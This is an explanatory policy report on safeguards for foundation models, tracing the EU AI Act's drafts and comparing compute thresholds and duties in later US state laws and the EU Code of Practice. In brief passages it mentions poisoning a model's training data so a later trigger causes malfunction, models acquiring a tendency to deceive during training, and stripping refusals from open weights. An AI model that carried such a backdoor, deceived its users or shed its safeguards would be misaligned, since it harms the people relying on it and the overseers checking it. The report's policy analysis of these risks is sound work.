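# Enhanced safeguards for foundation models: what an additional layer would need to address

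## Foundation models and the rules written for narrower systems

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Examples include GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Most people use them as chatbots, but the same models also write software, translate documents and run inside thousands of products from other firms. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models.

Developers build and sell a narrow AI system for one stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants or reading X-rays. Lawmakers mostly had systems like these in mind when they first wrote rules for AI, so the rules apply to particular uses. More recently, lawmakers and developers have begun to add a layer of safeguards on top of these rules that applies to the foundation model itself, or to the company that makes it.

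### How a foundation model is made and reaches users

Development starts with pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, often with computer code and images, and has a neural network repeatedly guess the next word. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called the model weights, to make later guesses slightly better. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in the whole process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several laws use it as a criterion for which developers they cover.

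Developers pre-train foundation models without a particular use in mind. Predicting text about chemistry, tax law and programming takes some grasp of all of them, so the finished model can do many things, and its developer learns what they are partly by testing it afterwards. *A law for foundation models*, a commentary from mid-2023 on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that such models may show capabilities their developers never envisioned. It also puts the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million, which partly explains why a few companies make the largest models and many others build on them.

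The developer then tunes the raw model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen material, made up of examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Because tuning works by changing the weights, anyone else who has them can tune the model again, including in ways the developer would not have chosen.

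The developer then releases the model to the public in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and offer the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and receive answers. Every request then passes through the developer's systems, where the developer can filter it, log it or close the account that sent it. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. People can run such an open-weight model on their own machines, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer's own use of a model (internal use), including in training and testing, often begins well before release.

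Several organisations may stand between the developer and the person whom the model finally affects. The OECD-site commentary describes a hypothetical case in which a European firm builds a product for screening job applications, using GPT-4 from OpenAI and tools and components from other suppliers. A city buys the product to screen applicants for posts at the city hall, who have probably never dealt with OpenAI. The firm knows what its product is for, but it did not choose the training data and may not be able to inspect it. OpenAI, which trained the model, may know little about the city. A firm that trained and sold its own narrow screening tool would know both how the tool was trained and what it was for.

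### The kinds of safeguard

Six kinds of safeguard come up again and again in the laws and in developers' own rules.

- Evaluation is the testing of a model, and a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm.
- Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from a model in service, for instance through trained refusals, filters and account bans.
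- Access limits settle who may use a model or one of its capabilities; under staged access the developer starts with vetted users and widens the circle as evidence comes in.
- Security protects the weights, and the computers that hold them, against theft and tampering.
- Monitoring means watching how people and products use a model, so as to catch misuse and failures that testing missed.
- Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone seriously wrong, and what the developer has done about it.

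Some developers tie these together in a safety framework, a published set of rules stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

Most of this list is familiar from the regulation of other products, and a maker of narrow systems could do nearly all of it. A foundation model changes who has to act and how much that party can know about the system's use. Access limits are a good example. In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, Brakel and Uuk (2023) proposed that developers carry out "know your customer" checks throughout a system's life. A developer would record what each business customer intended to do with the model, periodically check that the customer was doing it, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. A company that sells a system for reading X-rays has less need for such checks because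 it specified the use itself.

### From intended purpose to systemic risk, 2021–2023

The idea of a separate legal layer developed in the EU through successive drafts of the AI Act. The European Commission proposes a law, then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend it and must agree on one text. They settle their differences in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues. A different country chairs the Council every six months, so the drafts of the AI Act carry the names of several presidencies.

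The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* of 21 April 2021 took its method from product safety law, which covers machinery, medical devices and toys. It divided uses of AI into those posing an unacceptable risk, which it would ban, those posing a high risk, and those posing a low or minimal risk. Classification depended on the "intended purpose", the use that a provider states for its system in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission explained that it would consider the specific purpose and manner of a system's use as well as its function. The proposal treated two groups as high-risk: safety components of products that already needed a third-party check, and systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from just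 after the December 2023 deal, the impact assessment put high-risk applications at no more than 5% to 15% of the total.

For a narrow system the method works smoothly. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has stated a purpose, and that purpose is on the list. The company must then meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, go through an assessment before sale, monitor the product afterwards and report serious incidents. The draft also covered foreseeable misuse, which it defined as use that departs from the intended purpose in ways one could reasonably expect. All of these duties start from a declared purpose. Under the 2021 text, a company that supplied the software maker with a pre-trained model had to do little more than cooperate "as appropriate".

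The Council of the European Union first proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act's requirements. Its *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which the Slovenian presidency circulated on 29 November, added an article under which such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so putting one on the market would trigger none of those requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) recounts that duties would begin only once someone applied the system to a specific use that the Act covered. This approach was consistent with the draft's own terms, and it put the whole burden on downstream firms.

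France, which held the Council presidency next, reversed course and extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency that followed. Taylor Wessing describes this text as applying all the high-risk obligations, whereas *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes it as applying certain requirements, with the details left to a later implementing measure. Either way, the obligations still depended on high-risk use, and a provider could avoid them by excluding such uses in its terms. Brakel and Uuk called this a loophole and asked the negotiators to close it.

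OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council's vote, and by January it had more than 100 million users. Parliament voted later than the Council, so it could take account of this. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The amendments introduced the term "foundation model" into the draft. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition from the draft before the plenary vote: a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition does not mention a purpose.

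A new Article 28b set out nine obligations for the developers of these models, whatever the models' eventual uses. The OECD-site commentary describes the article as "an extra regulatory layer". Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. They would also have to test for properties including performance, safety and cybersecurity, and give firms building on the models enough documentation to understand them. In the hiring example, OpenAI would be responsible for the model, the European firm for the screening product and the city for how it used the product. The applicant would have a right to an explanation of the decision.

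The number of models the layer should cover was disputed from the start. Article 28b applied equally to the largest laboratories and to small research groups, and the commentary considered this the article's biggest problem because only the large companies could easily afford to comply. It suggested a category of "systemic foundation models", modelled on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that puts heavier duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Brakel and Uuk instead wanted the duties to apply to every general-purpose system, and they objected to the words "broad data at scale" because a developer might train a future model largely in simulated environments.

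The autumn negotiations took up the narrower idea. For the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the Spanish presidency proposed three tiers of rules. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, describes the first as transparency requirements for all foundation models and the second as additional requirements for "very capable" ones. A law firm's short history, CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), mentions a further group in the negotiations, general-purpose systems built on foundation models and "used at scale". Under a Spanish draft of 5 November, developers of the most powerful models would have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators had not yet settled how to identify these models. The Council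 wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act because it thought legislators should make so important a choice.

The tiers nearly collapsed after France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of a Council working group on 9 November. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' opposition to pressure from domestic companies, chiefly Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which feared falling further behind their American and Chinese competitors. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act.

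The Commission produced a compromise the next day. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which meant much the same. It kept a basic tier, in which developers would document how their models worked, and a higher tier for models that posed a "systemic risk", initially measured by computing power. Codes of practice would supply the practical detail. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* places the December settlement close to this text, between Spain's tiers and the codes that the three governments had wanted. Negotiators provisionally reached that settlement in a first session of 22 hours on 6 and 7 December, and agreed on the whole Act on 8 December.

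Under the deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must give some documentation to the authorities and to the firms that build on the model. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release on the deal lists model evaluations, adversarial testing, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity. A systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It has a significant effect on the EU's internal market because of a model's reach, and actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The negotiators agreed to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes a set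 amount, but developers may argue otherwise.

That definition handles some cases awkwardly. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raises the question of what happens to a risk that smaller models already pose, and that later becomes systemic, if the law counts only risks specific to the most capable models. It also identifies a gap in how the law treats narrow models. A firm that builds a high-risk product on a general-purpose model can now expect documentation by law, while a firm that builds the same product on a narrow model must still negotiate for it by contract, although narrow models also have familiar faults such as biased data.

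By the end of 2023, the EU had decided that foundation models would have their own layer of rules and had named its main parts, but it had left most of the details to codes of practice and technical standards. A duty to evaluate a model can mean anything from an afternoon of test questions to months of work by outside specialists, and a duty to mitigate risk does not ensure that a filter will stop someone who is trying to get past it. The remaining questions are what to add for these models beyond the rules for particular uses, and what evidence bears on that choice.

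## The argument over whether foundation models need their own safeguards

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set out the duties of a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 December 2027 as the date of application for listed uses. If the developer of a foundation model could meet the same duties in the same way, there would be little reason to write separate duties for foundation models.

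### The duties applied to a hiring tool

Article 9, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the company to identify the risks of its tool when employers use it for its intended purpose, and to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse. The company can do much of this before writing any software. For example, it can foresee that the tool may score women lower because it learned from a record of mostly male hires, that recruiters may reject everyone below a cut-off without reading the applications, or that an employer may use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* reprints the definition of intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so the company can also reduce the risks it must consider, for instance by offering the tool only for graduate posts in Germany.

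Before the sale, the company must test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set in advance to suit the tool's purpose. For example, the company might require that women's share of recommended applicants stay within a few percentage points of their share of qualified applicants. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible "in view of the intended purpose". For example, job applications from American software engineers are poor data for a tool that ranks nurses in Poland.

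Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, starting with the tool's intended purpose. Article 12 requires automatic logs that make the tool's functioning traceable to a degree that suits that purpose. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are meant to identify when the tool presents a risk or has changed substantially, to support monitoring after the sale, and to let the employer monitor the tool in operation. Article 13 requires the instructions for the employer to state the tool's accuracy, what might lower it and, where appropriate, how the tool performs for particular groups.

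Under Article 14, the recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, overrule a ranking and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and resistance to attacks, such as an applicant hiding text in a CV to raise the score.

All this may be expensive, and the company may do it badly. But it can work out what each duty means for its product.

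### The same duties applied to a foundation model

Risk management is difficult for the developer of a foundation model because the model has no intended purpose to start from. If the developer starts from everything its customers might do, the list runs from drafting advertisements to summarising medical records, and goes out of date as soon as another firm builds something new. A single error threshold makes no sense either, since an error rate that is harmless in advertisements could be dangerous in medical summaries. The developer cannot meet the duty to use representative data, because nobody can tell whether data are representative without knowing which people the model will affect. It also cannot put one accuracy figure in the instructions, or design the screen on which a recruiter overrules a ranking.

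Some of the duties are easier to apply to foundation models. The developer can document how it trained and tested the model. It can also log requests when the model runs on its own computers, and Brakel and Uuk proposed extending Article 12 to general-purpose systems. Firms building on a model would then tell its developer about events that presented a risk, much as software users submit bug reports, and suspend use. The security duty applies almost unchanged, because attackers can poison training data or manipulate inputs whatever the product is for. The Act gives the most capable models their own security provision in Article 55, though *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in both that article and Article 15.

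A supporter of the existing rules could answer that the developer need not meet the other duties, because the firm that turns the model into a hiring product has a purpose and can meet them itself. This is true of the thresholds, the instructions and the recruiter's screen. But the firm knows little about training data it did not choose, and it has no reason to test whether the model can also help someone break into a computer network. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, sensibly recommends that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain.

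### Where the differences come from

Because nobody can list the uses in advance, a developer's risk assessment has to start from possible harms. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to identify foreseeable misuses, such as automated disinformation and help with cyber, chemical or biological weapons. The developer then has to find out whether its model can do these things, which it often cannot know until after training. Article 9 requires the hiring company to test against metrics it defined beforehand. The Berkeley guidance adds extensive adversarial testing for dangerous capabilities, and asks developers to track important risks even when nobody can yet measure them.

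Flaws in a foundation model can also spread further than flaws in a single product. A faulty hiring tool harms people who apply to the employers that bought it, but a fault in a foundation model can pass into many hiring tools at once. The same mistaken association can then count against an applicant at firm after firm, and employers cannot catch it by comparing tools. Attacks can spread in the same way. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes an attacker who plants malicious messages in a model's training data so that a later event triggers a malfunction. Systems across the economy could then fail, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe on its own. This is a reason to make sure that reports of failures reach the developer, which can repair all the copies it serves.

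Misuse of a hiring tool tends to be limited to hiring, and the Act relies on the employer's staff to notice when something goes wrong, which works if they want to prevent harm. This kind of oversight does nothing to stop a person who asks a foundation model for help with a fraud, because the person overseeing the output is the one who intends the harm.

People disagree about whether the developer should answer for such a person. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation. He argues that the victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and that it would be "incoherent" to sue a power company because a customer misused electricity. The comparison is persuasive for everyday misuse, where the model adds little to what an offender could do anyway. It is weaker if the model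 supplies expertise that the offender lacks, since electricity does not provide any. It also concerns who pays after the harm, not whether the developer should take precautions beforehand.

Precautions built into a model may not last, since anyone with the weights can retrain it. Someone who removes a foundation model's refusals may gain a capability that the developer had tried to withhold from the public, whereas a customer who removes the warnings from a hiring tool ends up with a worse hiring tool.

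Finally, Article 9 requires testing before sale or first use, which is a reasonable deadline for a hiring tool because the tool cannot reject anyone until somebody uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list problems that could arise much earlier at a foundation-model developer. A foreign adversary could steal a training method and build powerful models of its own, or an insider could sabotage safety-critical systems. The developer could also use an unreleased model itself, for instance to make money on financial markets. Barrett and colleagues accordingly want developers to make go/no-go decisions before major stages of development and investment as well as before deployment.

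### Narrow tools with dangerous capabilities

Biological design tools complicate the view that generality is what makes foundation models different. These tools are models trained on DNA or protein sequences, and they propose new sequences with a property the user wants, such as binding to a particular target. As with the hiring tool, the developer can state the purpose, choose data to suit it and measure success. Yet a model that helps a biologist design a better vaccine could conceivably help someone else design a more harmful virus.

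Several of the differences above apply to this tool, even though it is narrow. Malicious use is a serious concern, someone with the weights can retrain it, and a thief can steal it before release. Its developer may learn which sequences it can design only after training it. But its uses are fairly easy to list, and a flaw in it would not spread to hiring, tax advice and schools.

The differences therefore have two separate causes. Generality explains why uses are hard to foresee and why flaws spread, and it supports duties to document the model, share information with the firms that build on it and collect reports from them. Dangerous capability explains most of the concern about misuse, removable safeguards and theft, and it supports capability testing, access limits and security for narrow tools as much as for general ones. Google accepted part of this in a position paper during the 2023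 negotiations, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, where it said that "small" models built with limited compute might pose substantial risks that a size threshold would miss.

A law confined to general models would leave this gap, and the ordinary high-risk rules would not fill it, because they cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring but not protein design. The counterexample shows that, in principle, a model need not be general to be dangerous, but how much such tools add to what a skilled biologist can already do is an empirical question.

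General models may also make narrow ones easier to use. Brakel and Uuk cite chemists who adapted a large language model to synthesise molecules. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a capable autonomous agent without dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has such data. Combining them could create serious risks that neither poses alone. An assessor who examined each model separately could pass both.

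### Regulating the use

People who agree that the older rules are missing something still disagree about whether new rules should apply to how a model is used, to the model itself or to the company that develops it.

Google's paper argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, because safety, quality and effects on fundamental rights depend on what an application does with a model. Google considered the number of users a poor guide to risk, since millions of people may use one model for trivial tasks while a few decision-makers in a critical sector use another with large consequences. It also argued that legislators could not write proportionate requirements without first specifying the risks they meant to address.

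Google also objected that the October 2023 tiers for foundation models and for general-purpose systems "at scale" overlapped. It complained that nobody could tell a less capable foundation model from a general-purpose system. If the number of high-risk applications also counted, a developer could fall under two regimes enforced by two regulators.

Rules on use may still not be enough, even though the complaint about overlap was reasonable and the December deal left out the separate category for systems at scale. According to Google's own paper, the prior presence of harmful capabilities drives risk, and the most capable models may have new capabilities that bring new risks. These capabilities exist before anyone chooses a use for the model. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which engineers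 can build into civilian or military machines.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks, such as a tendency to deceive, form during training. Users can rarely detect these risks, and rules about how people use a model do little good if the model might defraud them.

They also dispute the claim that use-based rules are less burdensome, citing House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses, to produce risk management plans and impact assessments when a system made decisions that materially affected access to jobs or services. It defined "decision" so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. An employer who used a language model to draft the job description might also have needed an assessment.

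This is good evidence against that bill but weaker evidence against use-based regulation in general, because legislators could define "decision" more narrowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that judges might have rejected the broadest readings. The argument about risks that form during training is stronger because better drafting would not answer it.

OpenAI's position differs from the one Google took in 2023. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026 for a federal framework covering the most capable AI systems in the United States. Under one part of it, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. Both companies have a commercial stake in the outcome, so their positions are weak evidence about which safeguards work.

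### Regulating the model

Regulating models is attractive because the work falls on a few developers, and everyone else can use the technology as they see fit. In the hiring example, one company would examine the model once, rather than hundreds of product makers each examining it with less information. The difficulty is deciding which models to cover.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied mainly on training compute to decide which models to cover. Google's paper had already criticized that criterion, pointing out that two developers could use equal compute but create different risks if only one of them checked its data carefully and kept testing for safety. But a compute threshold only determines whom a law should examine, and the examination is supposed to distinguish the careful developer from the careless one. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that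 using a proxy "is, in itself, no objection".

They complain that this proxy is getting worse. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released a first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller model called o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this type also improve when given more computing power after training, which a count of training compute leaves out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly warns about laws that assume larger pre-training runs lead to better capabilities. If that link breaks while progress continues, the laws could lose their effect just as risks from other methods grow.

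Even counting the compute is complicated, because developers restart failed training runs from an earlier point and use models to generate training data for other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that states would all count this compute the same way. If states differed, a model could be covered in one and exempt in another.

Google preferred to classify models by performance, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how they are made. Performance is closer to what people worry about, and testing it could in principle catch a small but dangerous model. Google acknowledged that the tests were immature and would need constant revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a dangerous test result brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A criterion that applies before testing avoids this problem.

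The two sides also disagreed about who should run the tests. Brakel and Uuk wanted an outside body to assess every general-purpose system because, they argued, private companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. Google thought requiring outside tests for every system was disproportionate. It argued that there were too few qualified testers and that the same people might see the secrets of several competitors. These are real obstacles to a hasty mandate, but confidentiality rules could deal with some of them, and none of them shows that a developer's tests of its own model are reliable.

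Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made a more basic objection. They argue that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A supplier and an impostor might both ask a model to write the same email telling a customer to pay an invoice, and no amount of training would let the model refuse only the impostor. On this view, much of the defence belongs elsewhere, such as in the systems that filter email and verify payments.

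The claim is right about cases like the invoice. It is less convincing when someone requests information that is dangerous in nearly anyone's hands, such as detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The ability to produce those instructions is a property of the model, even if the harm that follows depends on other things. The objection is therefore a reason not to certify a model as safe, but it only slightly weakens the case for testing the model's capabilities.

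Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that safety lies mainly in the systems and processes around a model, but they conclude that the law should instead focus on the company that serves the model to the public, because that company usually controls the filters, logs and accounts. This argument does not apply well to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's surrounding systems.

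### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should apply to companies that do AI research above a certain scale. Their sample text covers any developer that has spent, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of broadly capable AI, though they offer the figure as an illustration. These companies would have duties concerning their activities as a whole, including security, staff vetting and internal use.

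They compare banks with drug makers. A drug maker's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it ships, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight when an internal process fails, and American law regulates many financial firms at the level of the firm. A foundation model that its developer keeps altering and serving to millions of people is more like the bank's products. The hiring tool is more like a drug, at least if its maker tests it before shipping it and rarely changes it afterward.

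A company-based law would also be more practical than one that requires disclosure for each new model, because it would not have to define what counts as new. That is hard to define when developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under a company-based law, the developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions between those dates.

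A developer might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem to answer this concern sufficiently by arguing that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

Their answer to a second objection is less complete. The objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by developers who spend far less than $1 billion. They concede that company-based regulation may then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary for the largest developers. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict controls on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment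 in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

The biological design tool shows that the gap would exist even if capabilities did not spread in future. A university laboratory could build one on a small budget, and neither a spending threshold nor a test of generality would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems from their proposal, so this is more a limit on its scope than a mistake. But a legislature that adopted the proposal would still need a separate rule for such tools, probably based on what they can do.

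A law can also combine model-based and company-based regulation, because it has to settle both whom it covers and what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a mixed design in which training one model above a compute threshold would place the whole company under duties about its conduct. They think it could be a sensible intermediate step. It would cover theft, sabotage and internal use at the companies it applied to, but it would still select those companies by compute, which has the same weaknesses as before.

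## What laws and codes require, and of whom

Legislators have mostly chosen a mixed design that uses training compute to determine which developers are covered, then applies duties to much of what those developers do. The EU did this first in the AI Act. California followed in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, and many of their definitions match word for word.

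A developer in the EU must satisfy itself that a model's risks are acceptable and then explain why to a regulator, while a large developer in the three states must publish its own safety rules and follow them.

### Which developers the laws cover

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

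The states set the line ten times higher, at 10^26. California's Senate Bill 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model above that line. If the company and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Because affiliates count, a company cannot avoid those duties by dividing itself into subsidiaries.

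The same two figures appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which also uses 10^26.

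All three state laws cover only models designed for general output, so they leave out biological design tools. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also leave them out.

Developers and regulators can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight that training takes for each token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

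Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only these active parameters. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations per training token. It therefore passes the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens, and would pass the American threshold after about 340 trillion.

A larger model could easily fall between the EU and state compute thresholds. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so its developer would have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under the three state laws.

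The formula also shows why compute is becoming a weaker proxy for danger, since it leaves out data quality, the training method and the computing power a model uses while answering. If a better method let the developer of the 49-billion-parameter model reach the same capabilities with a fifth of the tokens, the model would need about 7 trillion tokens and 2 × 10^24 operations. It would then fall well under the EU threshold while being as dangerous as before. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

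The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more developers will be able to pass 10^26 with models that are unremarkable by then.

The state laws partly settle which compute counts toward the threshold. They include compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes along with the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. They do not mention compute used on abandoned runs or to generate training data, two items that Ball and Ramakrishnan expected states to count differently.

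Legislators expected the figures to go out of date. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that it will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria, which is a fair reason to keep using it for now. The legislature would have to pass any change the department recommends. The EU can move faster because the Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act.

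### The objection about burden and entrenchment

People who oppose these laws often argue that compliance costs protect the largest companies, because a developer with thousands of employees can spare ten to write risk reports and a start-up with thirty cannot. The European Parliament's Article 28b was open to this objection because it applied to developers of every size.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised a related concern when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she warned of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature had passed the bill in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding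 that amendments would follow. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the law close to California's.

The states answer the objection mainly by exempting almost everyone. The findings in California's law include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, developers who meet only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report. It covers the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, which many companies would put on a product page anyway. These developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must have a safety framework, publish risk assessments and report on internal use.

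This mostly answers the objection. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model will almost never do enough training of its own to be covered, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a compliance team. The largest developers also have less to do than the length of the laws suggests because, according to California's findings, they were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

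Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford, though. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it had anything to sell. It would not face the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

A law that exempts small developers doesn't address any risk they create. California's legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. That legislation would impose some of the burden that the current law avoids. Applying it only to models with particular dangerous capabilities could limit the burden, but someone would first have to test models for those capabilities.

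The EU has no revenue test, so a small firm that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations takes on the systemic-risk duties. Few are likely to, given the cost of training. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out the duties, lets small and mid-sized companies submit less detailed reports and ask for help from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

The Code also reduces the work for models that add little new risk. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

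- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer can then do without external evaluators for that risk. This seems a better way to limit the burden than a revenue test, because it depends on the model's risk and not on the developer's sales. But it relies on a sound choice of reference model. A model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 may qualify as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

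### Article 55 and the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 contains the duties that negotiators agreed in December 2023 for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It does not specify how much testing is enough or how small a risk has to be.

The Code supplies much of that detail. Independent experts prepared it, and signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers who sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others must do so another way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the two companies whose interests had helped turn Germany and France against binding rules in 2023. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the Commission's list does not include Meta.

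CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments:

1. Adopt, follow and update a safety framework.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks.
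3. Analyse each of them.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed.
5. Put safety mitigations in place.
6. Secure the model and the computers that hold it.
7. Report on the model to the AI Office.
8. Assign responsibility for risk within the company.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce risk.

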